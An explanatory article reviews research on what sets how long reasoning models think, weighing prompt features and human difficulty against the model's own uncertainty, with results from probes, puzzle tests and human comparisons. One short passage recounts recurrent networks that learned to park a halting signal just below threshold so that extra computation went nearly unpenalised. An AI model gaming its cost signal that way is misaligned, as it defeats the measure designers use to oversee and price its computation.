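# What controls how long a language model thinks: features of the prompt or its own uncertainty

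## What does adaptive computation mean in a language model, and what could control it?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained many language models to write out intermediate work before they answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) calls these reasoning models and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and its length in tokens, not counting the final answer, is the thinking length.

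Adaptive computation means spending different amounts of computation on different inputs. Language models do this when they think for longer on some prompts than others, and the range is wide. OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. There are two competing explanations for this variation. On the prompt-feature account, thinking length depends on how the prompt looks or how hard people would find it, regardless of the model's own chance of error. On the own-uncertainty account, it depends on a signal inside the model that tracks that chance of error. People who rely on the answers can treat a long trace as a warning if the own-uncertainty account is right, but if only the prompt-feature account is right, a model can think briefly about a question that looks easy even when its answer will be wrong.

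### Why writing more is the way to compute more

A transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. A 200-token response therefore takes 200 passes through the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*).

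An easy token therefore takes about as much computation as a hard one. The model runs the same layers to produce the word "the" as to produce the last digit of a long product. The computation per token does grow as the text gets longer, because each new token draws on all the text before it. But a standard transformer has no way to run a few extra layers when a step is difficult.

A model can, however, compute for longer by writing more tokens before it answers. Within one pass, the number of layers limits how many successive steps a calculation can have. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass can build on it. A model with 60 layers that writes a trace of 1,000 tokens can chain up to about 60,000 layer computations before it answers, compared with 60 if it answers with its first token. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the same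 limit when it says that without a trace there is no scratch work, no checking and no change of approach halfway.

In open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download), a special end-of-thinking token closes the trace. Like every other token in the vocabulary, it gets a probability at every step, and the answer begins once the software picks it. Thinking length is the number of steps before that happens. The architecture has no dedicated place to store a target length, and whether the activations nevertheless carry something like a plan for one is an empirical question.

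Developers also offer an effort setting, with levels that run from "low" or even "none" up to "max". On Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the service writes the effort value into the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, and Hallie explains that Anthropic trained the models to behave differently at each level. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict budget. At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at high effort. The effect of a level also depends on the model, and the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. A hard cap on output tokens, by contrast, cuts the text off at the limit even if the model hasn't finished.

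### Halting rules that engineers built in

Earlier systems adapted their computation by rules that anyone could look up. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating one internal state again and again. He added a halting unit that produced a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network kept updating on the same input until these numbers added up to at least 0.99, then moved on. Training set the weights of the halting unit, while Graves chose its form, its threshold and a price on time:

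total loss = prediction loss + τ × computation used

Without the penalty τ, he notes, a network tends to put off its prediction for as long as it can. The penalty makes it trade accuracy against speed, and its behaviour was quite sensitive to the value of τ. One test was to decide whether a list of up to 64 non-zero entries held an odd number of ones. A network without the mechanism made errors on almost 40% of lists, where guessing would give 50%. With the mechanism and a τ of 0.03 or less, mean error fell below 5%.

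Two of Graves's observations are directly relevant to reasoning models. First, when a network predicted text character by character, it spent more updates at transitions that were harder to predict, such as the spaces between words. But a space is also a surface feature, which a network could learn to recognise without any measure of its own uncertainty, so the correlation fits both accounts. Second, when Graves tried penalising the *expected* halting time instead, the networks learned to set the halting signal just below the threshold on the first update and then hold it at zero for any number of further updates, which added almost nothing to the penalty. The signal's value then no longer meant what Graves had intended.

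Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, brought the idea to transformers, and made confidence the explicit criterion. Their system computes a confidence score after each layer. If the score reaches a threshold, the model emits the token at once and skips the layers above. They tried three scores:

- the gap between the probabilities of the two leading tokens;
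- the similarity between the activations of one layer and those of the layer before, on the idea that a state which has stopped changing has settled;
- the output of a small linear classifier, which they trained on the activations to predict whether an early exit would be safe.

Exiting early could save a lot of computation. In a test on an 8-layer model that summarised news articles, each token exited at the first layer whose top choice matched that of the full stack. Because this required knowing the full stack's choice in advance, the test only gave a bound on the possible savings. It used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the score for overlap with reference summaries barely fell, from 38.32 to 38.24. The working system ran up to three times faster than the full model.

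The confidence scores in these exit decisions estimate whether further layers would change the token, not whether the token is right. A model's prediction can settle on a wrong answer in an early layer and remain the same through the later ones.

The rule for when a reasoning model stops thinking is somewhere in its weights, where nobody can look it up. Raschka describes the training recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its model R1. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a reward for the right format, but no reward for the trace itself. No engineer specified when the end-of-thinking token should appear, and training reinforced whatever stopping behaviour accompanied correct answers.

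### Five candidates

At least five quantities could be doing the controlling. They tend to rise and fall together, which is most of the difficulty.

| Candidate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | What anyone can read from the text alone: length, vocabulary, topic, format | A simple sum laid out like a competition problem |
| Human difficulty | How hard people find the problem, by their error rates, response times or expert labels | An exam question that most candidates got wrong |
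| Required work | The number of steps a correct method needs, whether or not the solver is sure of the answer | Multiplying two 12-digit numbers |
| Own success rate | The share of a model's repeated attempts at a prompt that are correct, under fixed settings | 3 correct answers in 20 attempts |
| Answer confidence | The probability a model assigns to its current candidate answer, or the certainty it states | 0.9 on "1912", halfway through a trace |

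A prompt's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to answer. Graves gives the example of Fermat, who wrote in a margin a conjecture that took three and a half centuries to prove. A task can also take many steps even when the model has little uncertainty. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 144 single-digit products before the adding starts. A model that got such multiplications right nearly every time by writing out the steps would still need hundreds of tokens. Anthropic gives a smaller example, in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its trace consists of three divisions and the result, with no second attempt or check.

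An obscure factual question, such as who was mayor of a small French town in 1911, can be answered in one step, by recalling the name. But a model that never learned the name will almost always be wrong. Its trace should be short if thinking length depends on the work required, and long if it depends on the model's chance of error.

"Uncertain" can mean that the model would probably be wrong if it answered now, or that it will probably be wrong even after it finishes working. Before the first step, the multiplication is uncertain only in the first sense. The model assigns almost no probability to any particular product of 23 or 24 digits, so its answer confidence is very low, but it will almost certainly be right once it finishes. The question about the mayor is uncertain in both senses from beginning to end. A model that kept writing until its answer confidence passed some threshold would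 produce a long trace for the multiplication, but so would a model that merely carried out the steps and stopped, so we can't tell from the long trace which of the two a model is doing.

In the mayor example, more writing will not produce a name the model never learned, so a well-trained model might show every sign of uncertainty and still stop quickly. A long trace on an obscure fact is therefore fairly good evidence that uncertainty drives length, while a short trace is weaker evidence against it.

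### Why "input or internal" is the wrong contrast

It is tempting to ask whether thinking length comes from the prompt or from inside the model. Before the first token, that question has no good answer. The weights are fixed, so every activation at that moment is a function of what the model has received:

activations = f(prompt, weights)

"Prompt" here means everything the model receives, including the developer's hidden instructions and, on Claude, the effort value. The model must derive any uncertainty about its answer from the prompt, using its weights. A separate program may therefore be able to predict thinking length from the text alone even if the model's uncertainty controls it, because the program may be picking up on features of the text that cause the uncertainty. Activations carry the topic and word count as well as any uncertainty, so a researcher who predicts thinking length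 from them has not confirmed that uncertainty controls it.

A better question is whether thinking length would change if the model's competence changed but the prompt did not. In the mayor example, we could train the model on the missing fact and then ask the question again in the same words. The model's success rate would go from near zero to near one, while the prompt's surface features and its difficulty for humans would stay the same. If prompt features control thinking length, the trace should be as long as before, but if the model's own uncertainty controls it, the length should change, presumably by getting shorter.

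Two things can confound the comparison. Extra training may change when the model stops on all prompts, so a researcher also needs control questions on which competence stayed the same. A more competent model may also use a shorter method, which shortens the trace regardless of any change in its uncertainty. The mayor question avoids this second problem because recall takes one step both before and after training, but most mathematics questions don't.

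A causal graph keeps these routes separate. An arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second:

- prompt → surface features → thinking length
- prompt → required work → thinking length, because the model has to write the steps
- prompt and competence → chance of error → internal success estimate → thinking length
- training habits and effort setting → thinking length

The internal success estimate is whatever information in the activations predicts whether this particular model will answer correctly. The two accounts disagree about the last arrow in the third line. A model could contain such an estimate without it affecting when the trace ends.

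Human difficulty is not listed separately because no model observes the error rates of exam candidates while it answers. Human difficulty can affect how long a model thinks only through cues in the text that the model has learned to associate with it, for instance because people in its training data wrote longer solutions to problems they found hard.

The graph also shows why a correlation between errors and long traces is weak evidence for the disputed arrow. A prompt that requires many steps gives a model more to write and more chances to make a mistake, so length and error rise together even without that arrow.

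Two kinds of decision affect how long a model thinks. The first comes before the first token, when the model may skip the reasoning trace or open it in a way that suits a short or a long one. Only the prompt, the settings and the weights can affect this decision, and the relevant uncertainty is about whether the model will eventually succeed. The second recurs at each possible stopping point, typically after the model has written a candidate answer, when it either ends the trace or starts checking. By then the activations also depend on the tokens written so far. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, two runs on the same prompt can reach different states, and no feature of the prompt can explain the difference. The relevant uncertainty is now about whether the model would be wrong if it answered immediately. The model's own uncertainty could control one of these decisions but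 not the other.

### Instruments for testing the arrows

Researchers look for an internal success estimate by training a linear probe, a linear function that predicts some quantity from a model's activations. The exit classifier that Schuster and colleagues built is also a linear function of the activations, but its output determines when computation stops. A probe's output doesn't affect the model, so a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

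To find out whether the model uses it, researchers add a vector to the model's activations during a run and see how its behaviour changes, a method called activation steering. (Anthropic's guide uses "steering" differently, to mean written instructions about how much to think.) If pushing the activations towards "likely to fail" lengthens the trace, that is evidence for the disputed causal link from the model's uncertainty to how long it thinks, as long as the vector has not also changed something else.

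Two statistics recur in this literature. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items match, such as rankings by thinking length and by error rate, and runs from −1 to 1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case (say, a correct answer) above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

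### How developers describe automatic thinking

In their documentation, the companies mostly attribute the amount of reasoning to complexity. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the models by default adjust their reasoning to "the complexity of the request". Anthropic uses the same phrase for Claude, along with the developer's chosen configuration. OpenAI writes, in a guide whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and think harder on complex ones.

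None of this distinguishes between the five candidates. A complex request might be one that looks technical, one that people find hard, one that takes many steps or one that the model tends to get wrong. The examples tend to be kinds of task that a person could classify by reading the prompt. Google advises developers to choose minimal or low thinking for "Where was DeepMind founded?" and the maximum for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Anthropic contrasts a simple factual question, which may get no trace, with a multistep maths problem. Neither guide uses a question about an obscure fact as its example, though the two accounts would predict different amounts of thinking for such a question.

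Two of the descriptions refer partly to the model's own state. Anthropic's guide to steering adds that Claude also judges whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. That depends on competence, since reasoning cannot improve an answer that the model already has right. Hallie goes further. In her account, the effort level sets "how thorough and certain it needs to be" before Claude treats a task as done, and Claude updates how certain it is as results come in. The wording about complexity fits the decision made before the first token, and Hallie's fits the decision to stop. Together they would mean that prompt features set how much thinking the model is initially allowed, and its confidence determines when it stops.

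But these are guides for customers, who need to know what to expect from a setting and what it will cost. The statement that Claude "weighs" complexity summarises its behaviour but isn't evidence of the mechanism, because it would be equally true of a model that had learned to write more whenever a prompt contained an equation. If a model learned its stopping rule from training on final answers, its developers would have to run experiments to find that rule, as outside researchers would.

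Outside researchers can do only part of that work on the leading commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how many thinking tokens a response used, so anyone can measure thinking length on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. But both companies provide summaries instead of the raw trace, and neither gives access to activations. Probing and steering require a model that researchers can run themselves, so the detailed evidence comes mostly from small and mid-sized open-weight models from 2025.

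## Does thinking length rise with difficulty, and what does that show?

On average it does, and the pattern is older than most of today's reasoning models. Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *HARP*, collected 5,409 problems from American school mathematics competitions and sorted them into six levels, following expert ratings of how hard each contest is. They then ran ten models on the 4,780 problems whose short answers software could check. OpenAI had trained two of the ten, o1-preview and o1-mini, to reason before answering. The other eight belonged to the Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o families, whose developers had presumably not trained them to think for longer. All ten wrote more on harder problems. (For the o1 models the count includes both the hidden trace and the visible answer, so it is slightly more than thinking length.)

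The problems came with about two human-written solutions each, on average, and those solutions also got longer as the difficulty level rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from their training data how long to think. If so, the models could think longer on harder problems without estimating their own chance of error.

But the models also failed more often on the harder levels. On the hardest 197 problems, o1-mini got 41.1% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 9.6%. When Yue and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, its success rate fell as the level rose. So Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most on the problems that people found hardest, which were also the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

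### Human response times and model tokens

A contest level is a coarse measure of how hard a problem is for people. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer one, the time people take to respond to each problem. The researchers gave the same problems to human volunteers and reasoning models, and compared the volunteers' response times with the number of tokens in the models' traces. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

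The published study covers seven tasks:

- arithmetic in digits;
- arithmetic in words;
- syllogisms;
- judgements of whether statements are logically consistent;
- relational reasoning, where the solver combines several stated relations to infer another;
- intuitive judgements about short physical and social scenes;
- puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

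*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within tasks and reached 0.97 across them. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, one for each task, and many quantities that differ between a small sum and a grid puzzle, including prompt length, would also produce a high correlation. The within-task correlation of 0.57 is more informative because problems within a task look more alike, but it corresponds to only about a third of the variation. It also depends on the task. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the released data and found Spearman correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 on the ARC puzzles across five open-weight reasoning models,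 including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, the correlation was −0.05.

### The dispute over what the correlation means

In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, ran three letters criticizing it, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues called the match between thinking length and human difficulty an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. Hu and Wang describe their position as a claim about how humans and models allocate effort, not about the steps they carry out. Even if Dujmović is right, thinking length still rises with human difficulty in these models, and both accounts have to explain why.

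In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's trace on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They also found that the model wrote a similar number of tokens for single-digit and double-digit sums, although people took longer over the double-digit ones. They argue that the training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, and that the model reproduces this pattern instead of responding to difficulty.

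The accuracy result is good evidence that much of the text was unnecessary for getting the answer right, but weaker evidence about what controls the amount of text. A model could write more whenever it was unsure, even if the extra writing never improved its answers, and shortening the trace would then not change accuracy. The result therefore counts against the idea that each problem gets the tokens it needs, but it is consistent with both the prompt-feature account and the own-uncertainty account.

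The comparison of sums used only 12 problems, and later work complicates it. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces do capture the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B with four arithmetic contrasts: addition against subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers against three, and one-digit against two-digit numbers. They ran each contrast in digits and in words, at three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

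That count overstates the evidence somewhat. The 48 comparisons are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, and the settings barely changed the average number of tokens on arithmetic. Some of the differences were also not statistically significant. Including a third number in the sum had a large and reliable effect. Carrying had a smaller effect, which for sums in digits was significant only in the larger model. People also showed a reliable carry effect for sums in digits, but not for sums in words. These results make it unlikely that the models use one standard length for all arithmetic, but a rule based on the number of terms and digits in the prompt would still explain most of the pattern.

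Hu and Wang also report that the correlation with human response times stays almost the same from low to high effort. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its thinking across problems and that the effort setting only imposes a ceiling. This was a weak test, because the setting changed thinking length only modestly, including on the longer tasks, and such small changes were unlikely to disturb the correlation. The statistical comparisons between settings were also inconclusive.

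Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the traces of a larger one, tests the explanation from training data more directly. In work that Hu and Wang summarise, the larger models, which were trained by reinforcement with rewards for correct answers, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for the distilled models. If copying demonstrations were enough to produce the regularity, the distilled models should have kept more of it. Reinforcement seems to add something, which could be a better ability to recognise which prompts need long answers or a signal of the model's own uncertainty.

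In the third letter, Y. Hu argued that the length of a trace need not measure the effort of solving a problem, because a trace may help produce the text that follows without faithfully recording the computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces can predict how much effort a problem takes people even if the traces aren't faithful. Hu and Wang agree, and point out that people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning aren't a transparent record either.

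### Does the number of tokens measure computation?

A longer trace clearly uses more computation, since the model runs a full pass for every token. But the token count includes both passes that advance the solution and passes that repeat it. When Yue and colleagues looked at outputs that had hit the length limit, they found models adding length without useful work, by repeating one sequence of tokens or working through an endless series of cases. They could not inspect the hidden traces of the o1 models.

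*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on the computation within each pass. The method converts the activations after every layer into a provisional prediction of the next token and compares it with the prediction after the last layer. The two agree early on for some tokens, but for others, called deep-thinking tokens, the provisional prediction is still changing in the deepest layers. The idea resembles Schuster and colleagues' early exits, except that the model still runs every layer. In models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, the share of deep-thinking tokens predicted correct answers to difficult mathematics and science questions better than the length of the trace did.

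A prediction might change late because of a rare name or an awkward word choice rather than reasoning. The measure does show that two traces of equal length can differ in what happens inside the model, so it is risky to treat a long trace as evidence of great effort. But the two accounts differ on when the end-of-thinking token appears, so token count is the right measure for comparing them, regardless of what the tokens contributed. Token counts should be compared only within one model, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

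### Where the regularity breaks

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 spent more tokens on squaring a number than on adding numbers and then squaring the result. The second task has an extra step, so its trace should have been longer if thinking length followed either the work required or the difficulty for humans. The model's own uncertainty could explain the result only if R1 was less sure of its answer when it just had to square a number. That would be odd, but repeated attempts at both tasks could settle it. The shorter wording may also have happened to trigger a habit of checking. One reversal in one model shows that required work doesn't determine thinking length, but it doesn't identify what does.

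A larger exception comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time and never a larger disc onto a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves,

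so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini thought for longer as the puzzles grew, but only up to a point. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, thinking length began to fall, although the models still had tokens to spend.

Critics objected mainly to the claim that reasoning had collapsed. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the test required models to print every move, and that the full list for a large puzzle can exceed the output limit. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. When asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could handle much larger puzzles. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution at the larger sizes, but the scoring still counted the models' answers as failures.

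These objections also affect how to interpret the fall in thinking length. A model may stop early simply because it recognises that it can't print 30,000 moves, however sure it is of the method. All three models are also well over a year old, and thinking length in current models may start to fall at a different level of difficulty, or not fall at all.

If we take the fall at face value, it contradicts the simplest version of the own-uncertainty account, in which more uncertainty always means more thinking. On the largest puzzles the models were almost certain to fail, yet they thought for less time. A version that includes the expected benefit of more work fares better. Wang sets out such a rule, which comes from research on how people and machines should ration their thinking:

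value of another step = expected improvement in the result − cost of the step

The solver continues while this value is positive. More thinking gains little on an easy problem, where the answer is already right, or on a hopeless one, like the question about the mayor. Thinking length should therefore be greatest on problems between these extremes, which is roughly the pattern Shojaee and colleagues found.

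If uncertainty can either lengthen or shorten a trace, the uncertainty account can fit almost any curve after the fact, unless researchers first measure how much the model's answers improve with extra thinking at each puzzle size. The prompt-feature account is flexible in the same way, because the number of discs is written in the prompt and a model might have learned that requests for enormous lists usually get a brief answer.

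### Why both accounts fit the regularity

Harder problems tend to be worded differently and to need more steps, and each extra step adds text and a chance of error. A calculation shows how strong a correlation the number of steps alone can produce. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens for every step and gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It keeps no estimate of its uncertainty and stops after the last step.

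| Steps | Thinking length | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 tokens | 82% |
| 50 | 1,000 tokens | 36% |
| 100 | 2,000 tokens | 13% |

Ranking such problems by thinking length gives the same order as ranking them by error rate, a Spearman correlation of 1. Human response times would also correlate with thinking length, because people take longer over problems with more steps. An observer might conclude that the model thinks longer when it is likely to be wrong, but we built it without any signal of its likely error. The number of steps is a common cause of both length and error.

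The data behind the 2025 study have this structure. The reasoning models in Wang's reanalysis were right almost every time on arithmetic, the cheapest task. On ARC, the most expensive, DeepSeek-R1 got about 80% of its scored answers wrong, gpt-oss-120b 83% and QwQ-32B 95%. The ranking of those two tasks by human response time is also their ranking by the models' own error rate. (Wang goes on to compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same item, which removes part of this problem.)

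The GPT-OSS models made almost no errors on these arithmetic problems, yet they reliably wrote more when there were three numbers to combine instead of two. Success rates barely differed, so they can hardly explain the increase, but either the extra step or the longer prompt could easily explain it. At least some of the variation in thinking length therefore has nothing to do with the chance that the final answer will be wrong. This result doesn't show whether uncertainty adds to thinking length on problems where the models do fail.

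To find out, researchers need items on which the factors disagree. Yue and colleagues may have come across some by accident. The two Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on the hardest problems than on somewhat easier ones, and often switched to the right answer without justifying it. Yue and colleagues suspect that these problems had been in the training data. A memorised competition problem looks hard and is hard for people, but this particular model can answer it from recall. The accounts make different predictions for it, as they do for other mismatched items:

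| Item | If prompt features set the length | If the model's own uncertainty sets it |
|---|---|---|
| A hard competition problem that the model has memorised | Long trace | Short trace |
| A question that people find easy and the model usually gets wrong | Short trace | Long trace, provided that more thinking could help |
| A simple sum laid out like a competition problem | Long trace if surface features matter, short if human difficulty does | Short trace, unless the layout causes errors |
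| A long routine calculation that the model always gets right | Long trace if it looks long or takes people a long time | Only as long as the steps require, with no extra checking |

The last row is the least useful because a long trace is consistent with both accounts, as it was for the 12-digit multiplication. The first two rows are better tests, but researchers can't choose items for them from human ratings alone. A question that one model gets wrong may be trivial for another, so researchers have to measure the success rate of the model they are studying on each candidate item.

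## Do models represent their own chance of success separately from human difficulty?

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, collected human difficulty scores and models' own success rates for the same mathematics problems. They trained separate linear probes to predict each quantity from activations recorded before the model wrote its first token, and both kinds worked. They also compared output length with both quantities and concluded that reasoning length reflects human difficulty "rather than model uncertainty". The probe results are fairly well supported, but the conclusion about length doesn't follow from their analysis.

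The problems come from E2H-AMC, a set of about 4,000 questions from the American Mathematics Competitions. Each has a human difficulty score between 0 and 1, based on the results of secondary-school students who sat the contests. The scores come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates students' abilities and problems' difficulties together. In its simplest form it assumes

P(student solves problem) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

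so a student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Unlike a raw percentage of correct answers, the score doesn't make a problem look easy just because strong students attempted it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates by sampling 50 attempts at each problem from each of two small mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These models write out a solution but have no separate reasoning trace. The researchers sampled only five attempts per problem at each effort setting from the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B because of the cost.

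The probes used the model's activations at the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's prompt to mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers trained each probe on 640 problems, used another 160 to choose the layer and token that worked best, and tested the chosen probe once on the remaining 2,975. Two baselines made the same predictions from the text alone. One used only the number of words in the prompt, and the other used word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare in other problems. The table gives the Spearman correlations between predicted and measured values.

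| Predicted from | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human difficulty** | | | | | |
| Activations (linear probe) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Prompt length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Own success rate** | | | | | |
| Activations (linear probe) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
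| Word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Prompt length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

### What the correlations show

The linear probe beats both baselines in every column, so the activations contain information about both quantities that word counts miss. But word counts alone capture much of the information about human difficulty, reaching 0.72 to 0.74, presumably because words like "logarithm" tend to appear in problems that students find hard.

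Lugoloobi and colleagues have good evidence that the success probe is more than a poor copy of the difficulty probe. At all three effort settings, its predictions were better than the students' difficulty scores for guessing whether the majority of GPT-OSS-20B's five answers to a problem would be correct. A noisy copy of human difficulty could hardly do better than human difficulty itself. The correlation between predicted success and human difficulty also weakened, from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort.

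They interpret the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 as a sign that more reasoning makes the model's success harder to extract from its activations. The word-frequency baseline suggests that at least part of the fall occurred because the success rates themselves became harder to predict. Its correlation with success also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25 over the same settings, even though it doesn't use activations.

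One likely cause is ties between problems. With five attempts, a problem can get only six scores, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, and as the model improves, more problems share the top score. GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer was right on 60.3% of the E2H-AMC problems at low effort and 83.7% at high effort. Suppose that 40% of problems scored 5 out of 5 at low effort and 75% at high effort, with the rest spread evenly over the other scores. Even a probe that ranked every problem perfectly could then reach a Spearman correlation of at most about 0.96 at low effort and 0.76 at high effort.

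Lugoloobi and colleagues report a similar decline for probes trained directly on whether the majority answer is correct. The AUROC fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort on E2H-AMC, and from 0.78 to 0.64 when averaged over three other mathematics sets. One of those three, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of them right at high effort, so its AUROC of 0.375, which is worse than chance, depends on where the probe ranked two failures. More reasoning didn't weaken the signal on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, where the AUROC was 0.85 at low effort and 0.86 at high effort.

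### Earlier probes for difficulty and success

The idea that a model might contain an advance estimate of its success is older than reasoning models. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on a language model to predict whether the model knew the answer to a question, with promising results.

Later studies often probed for difficulty instead. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 open-weight models, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families. The probes' predictions had a correlation of up to 0.88 with human difficulty on E2H-AMC, but only up to 0.58 with the difficulty labels on GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose labels came from language models' success rates. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode human difficulty better than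 difficulty for language models. But the two datasets contain different problems, and the GSM8K labels describe other models rather than the one being probed, two flaws that the 2026 study avoids.

In their results, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82 on E2H-AMC, not far below the 0.88 of a 70-billion-parameter model. A model that small can presumably solve few of these problems, so representing how hard people find a problem doesn't seem to require being able to solve it.

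Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems annotated with difficulty levels. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe predicted the levels of new problems and rated GSM8K's elementary word problems near the bottom. However, the tested models were also less accurate at higher levels, so a probe trained on those levels could be detecting the model's chance of failure, human difficulty or both.

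They also compared the probe's output with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The probe often indicated high difficulty at tokens where entropy was not high. This distinguishes difficulty from uncertainty about the next token, but not from uncertainty about the final answer, which matters most here. A model can be uncertain which of two synonyms to write next and still be confident in its final answer.

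Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, probed for success itself, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They let each model answer thousands of trivia questions once, then averaged its activations over the questions it got right and over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction:

direction = mean activation (correct) − mean activation (incorrect)

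The further a new question's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly. The direction found on trivia also predicted success on questions about city locations, birth years and Olympic medals. Some of the models answered "I don't know" without being told to, mostly on questions that scored low along this direction. On GSM8K, however, the trivia direction predicted success little better than chance.

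To check whether the predictions relied on cues in the wording, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues repeated them using question embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, from a separate OpenAI model. The embeddings did slightly better than the activations on trivia, where training and test questions were alike, but worse on the other factual sets. The activations led by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and 10 to 22 on birth years. The researchers take this as evidence that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence. However, the evidence comes from short factual answers, and they prompted their one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, in the same way as the others.

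### Self-knowledge or cues in the question?

A probe can predict success without detecting anything like self-knowledge. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that only detects history questions will predict its success well. Question format is another cue, because a model that guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how well cues in the question, such as its topic and type, predict whether a model will answer correctly. The study used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which can represent these cues but is too small to hold much factual knowledge. The encoder's output alone predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the question set.

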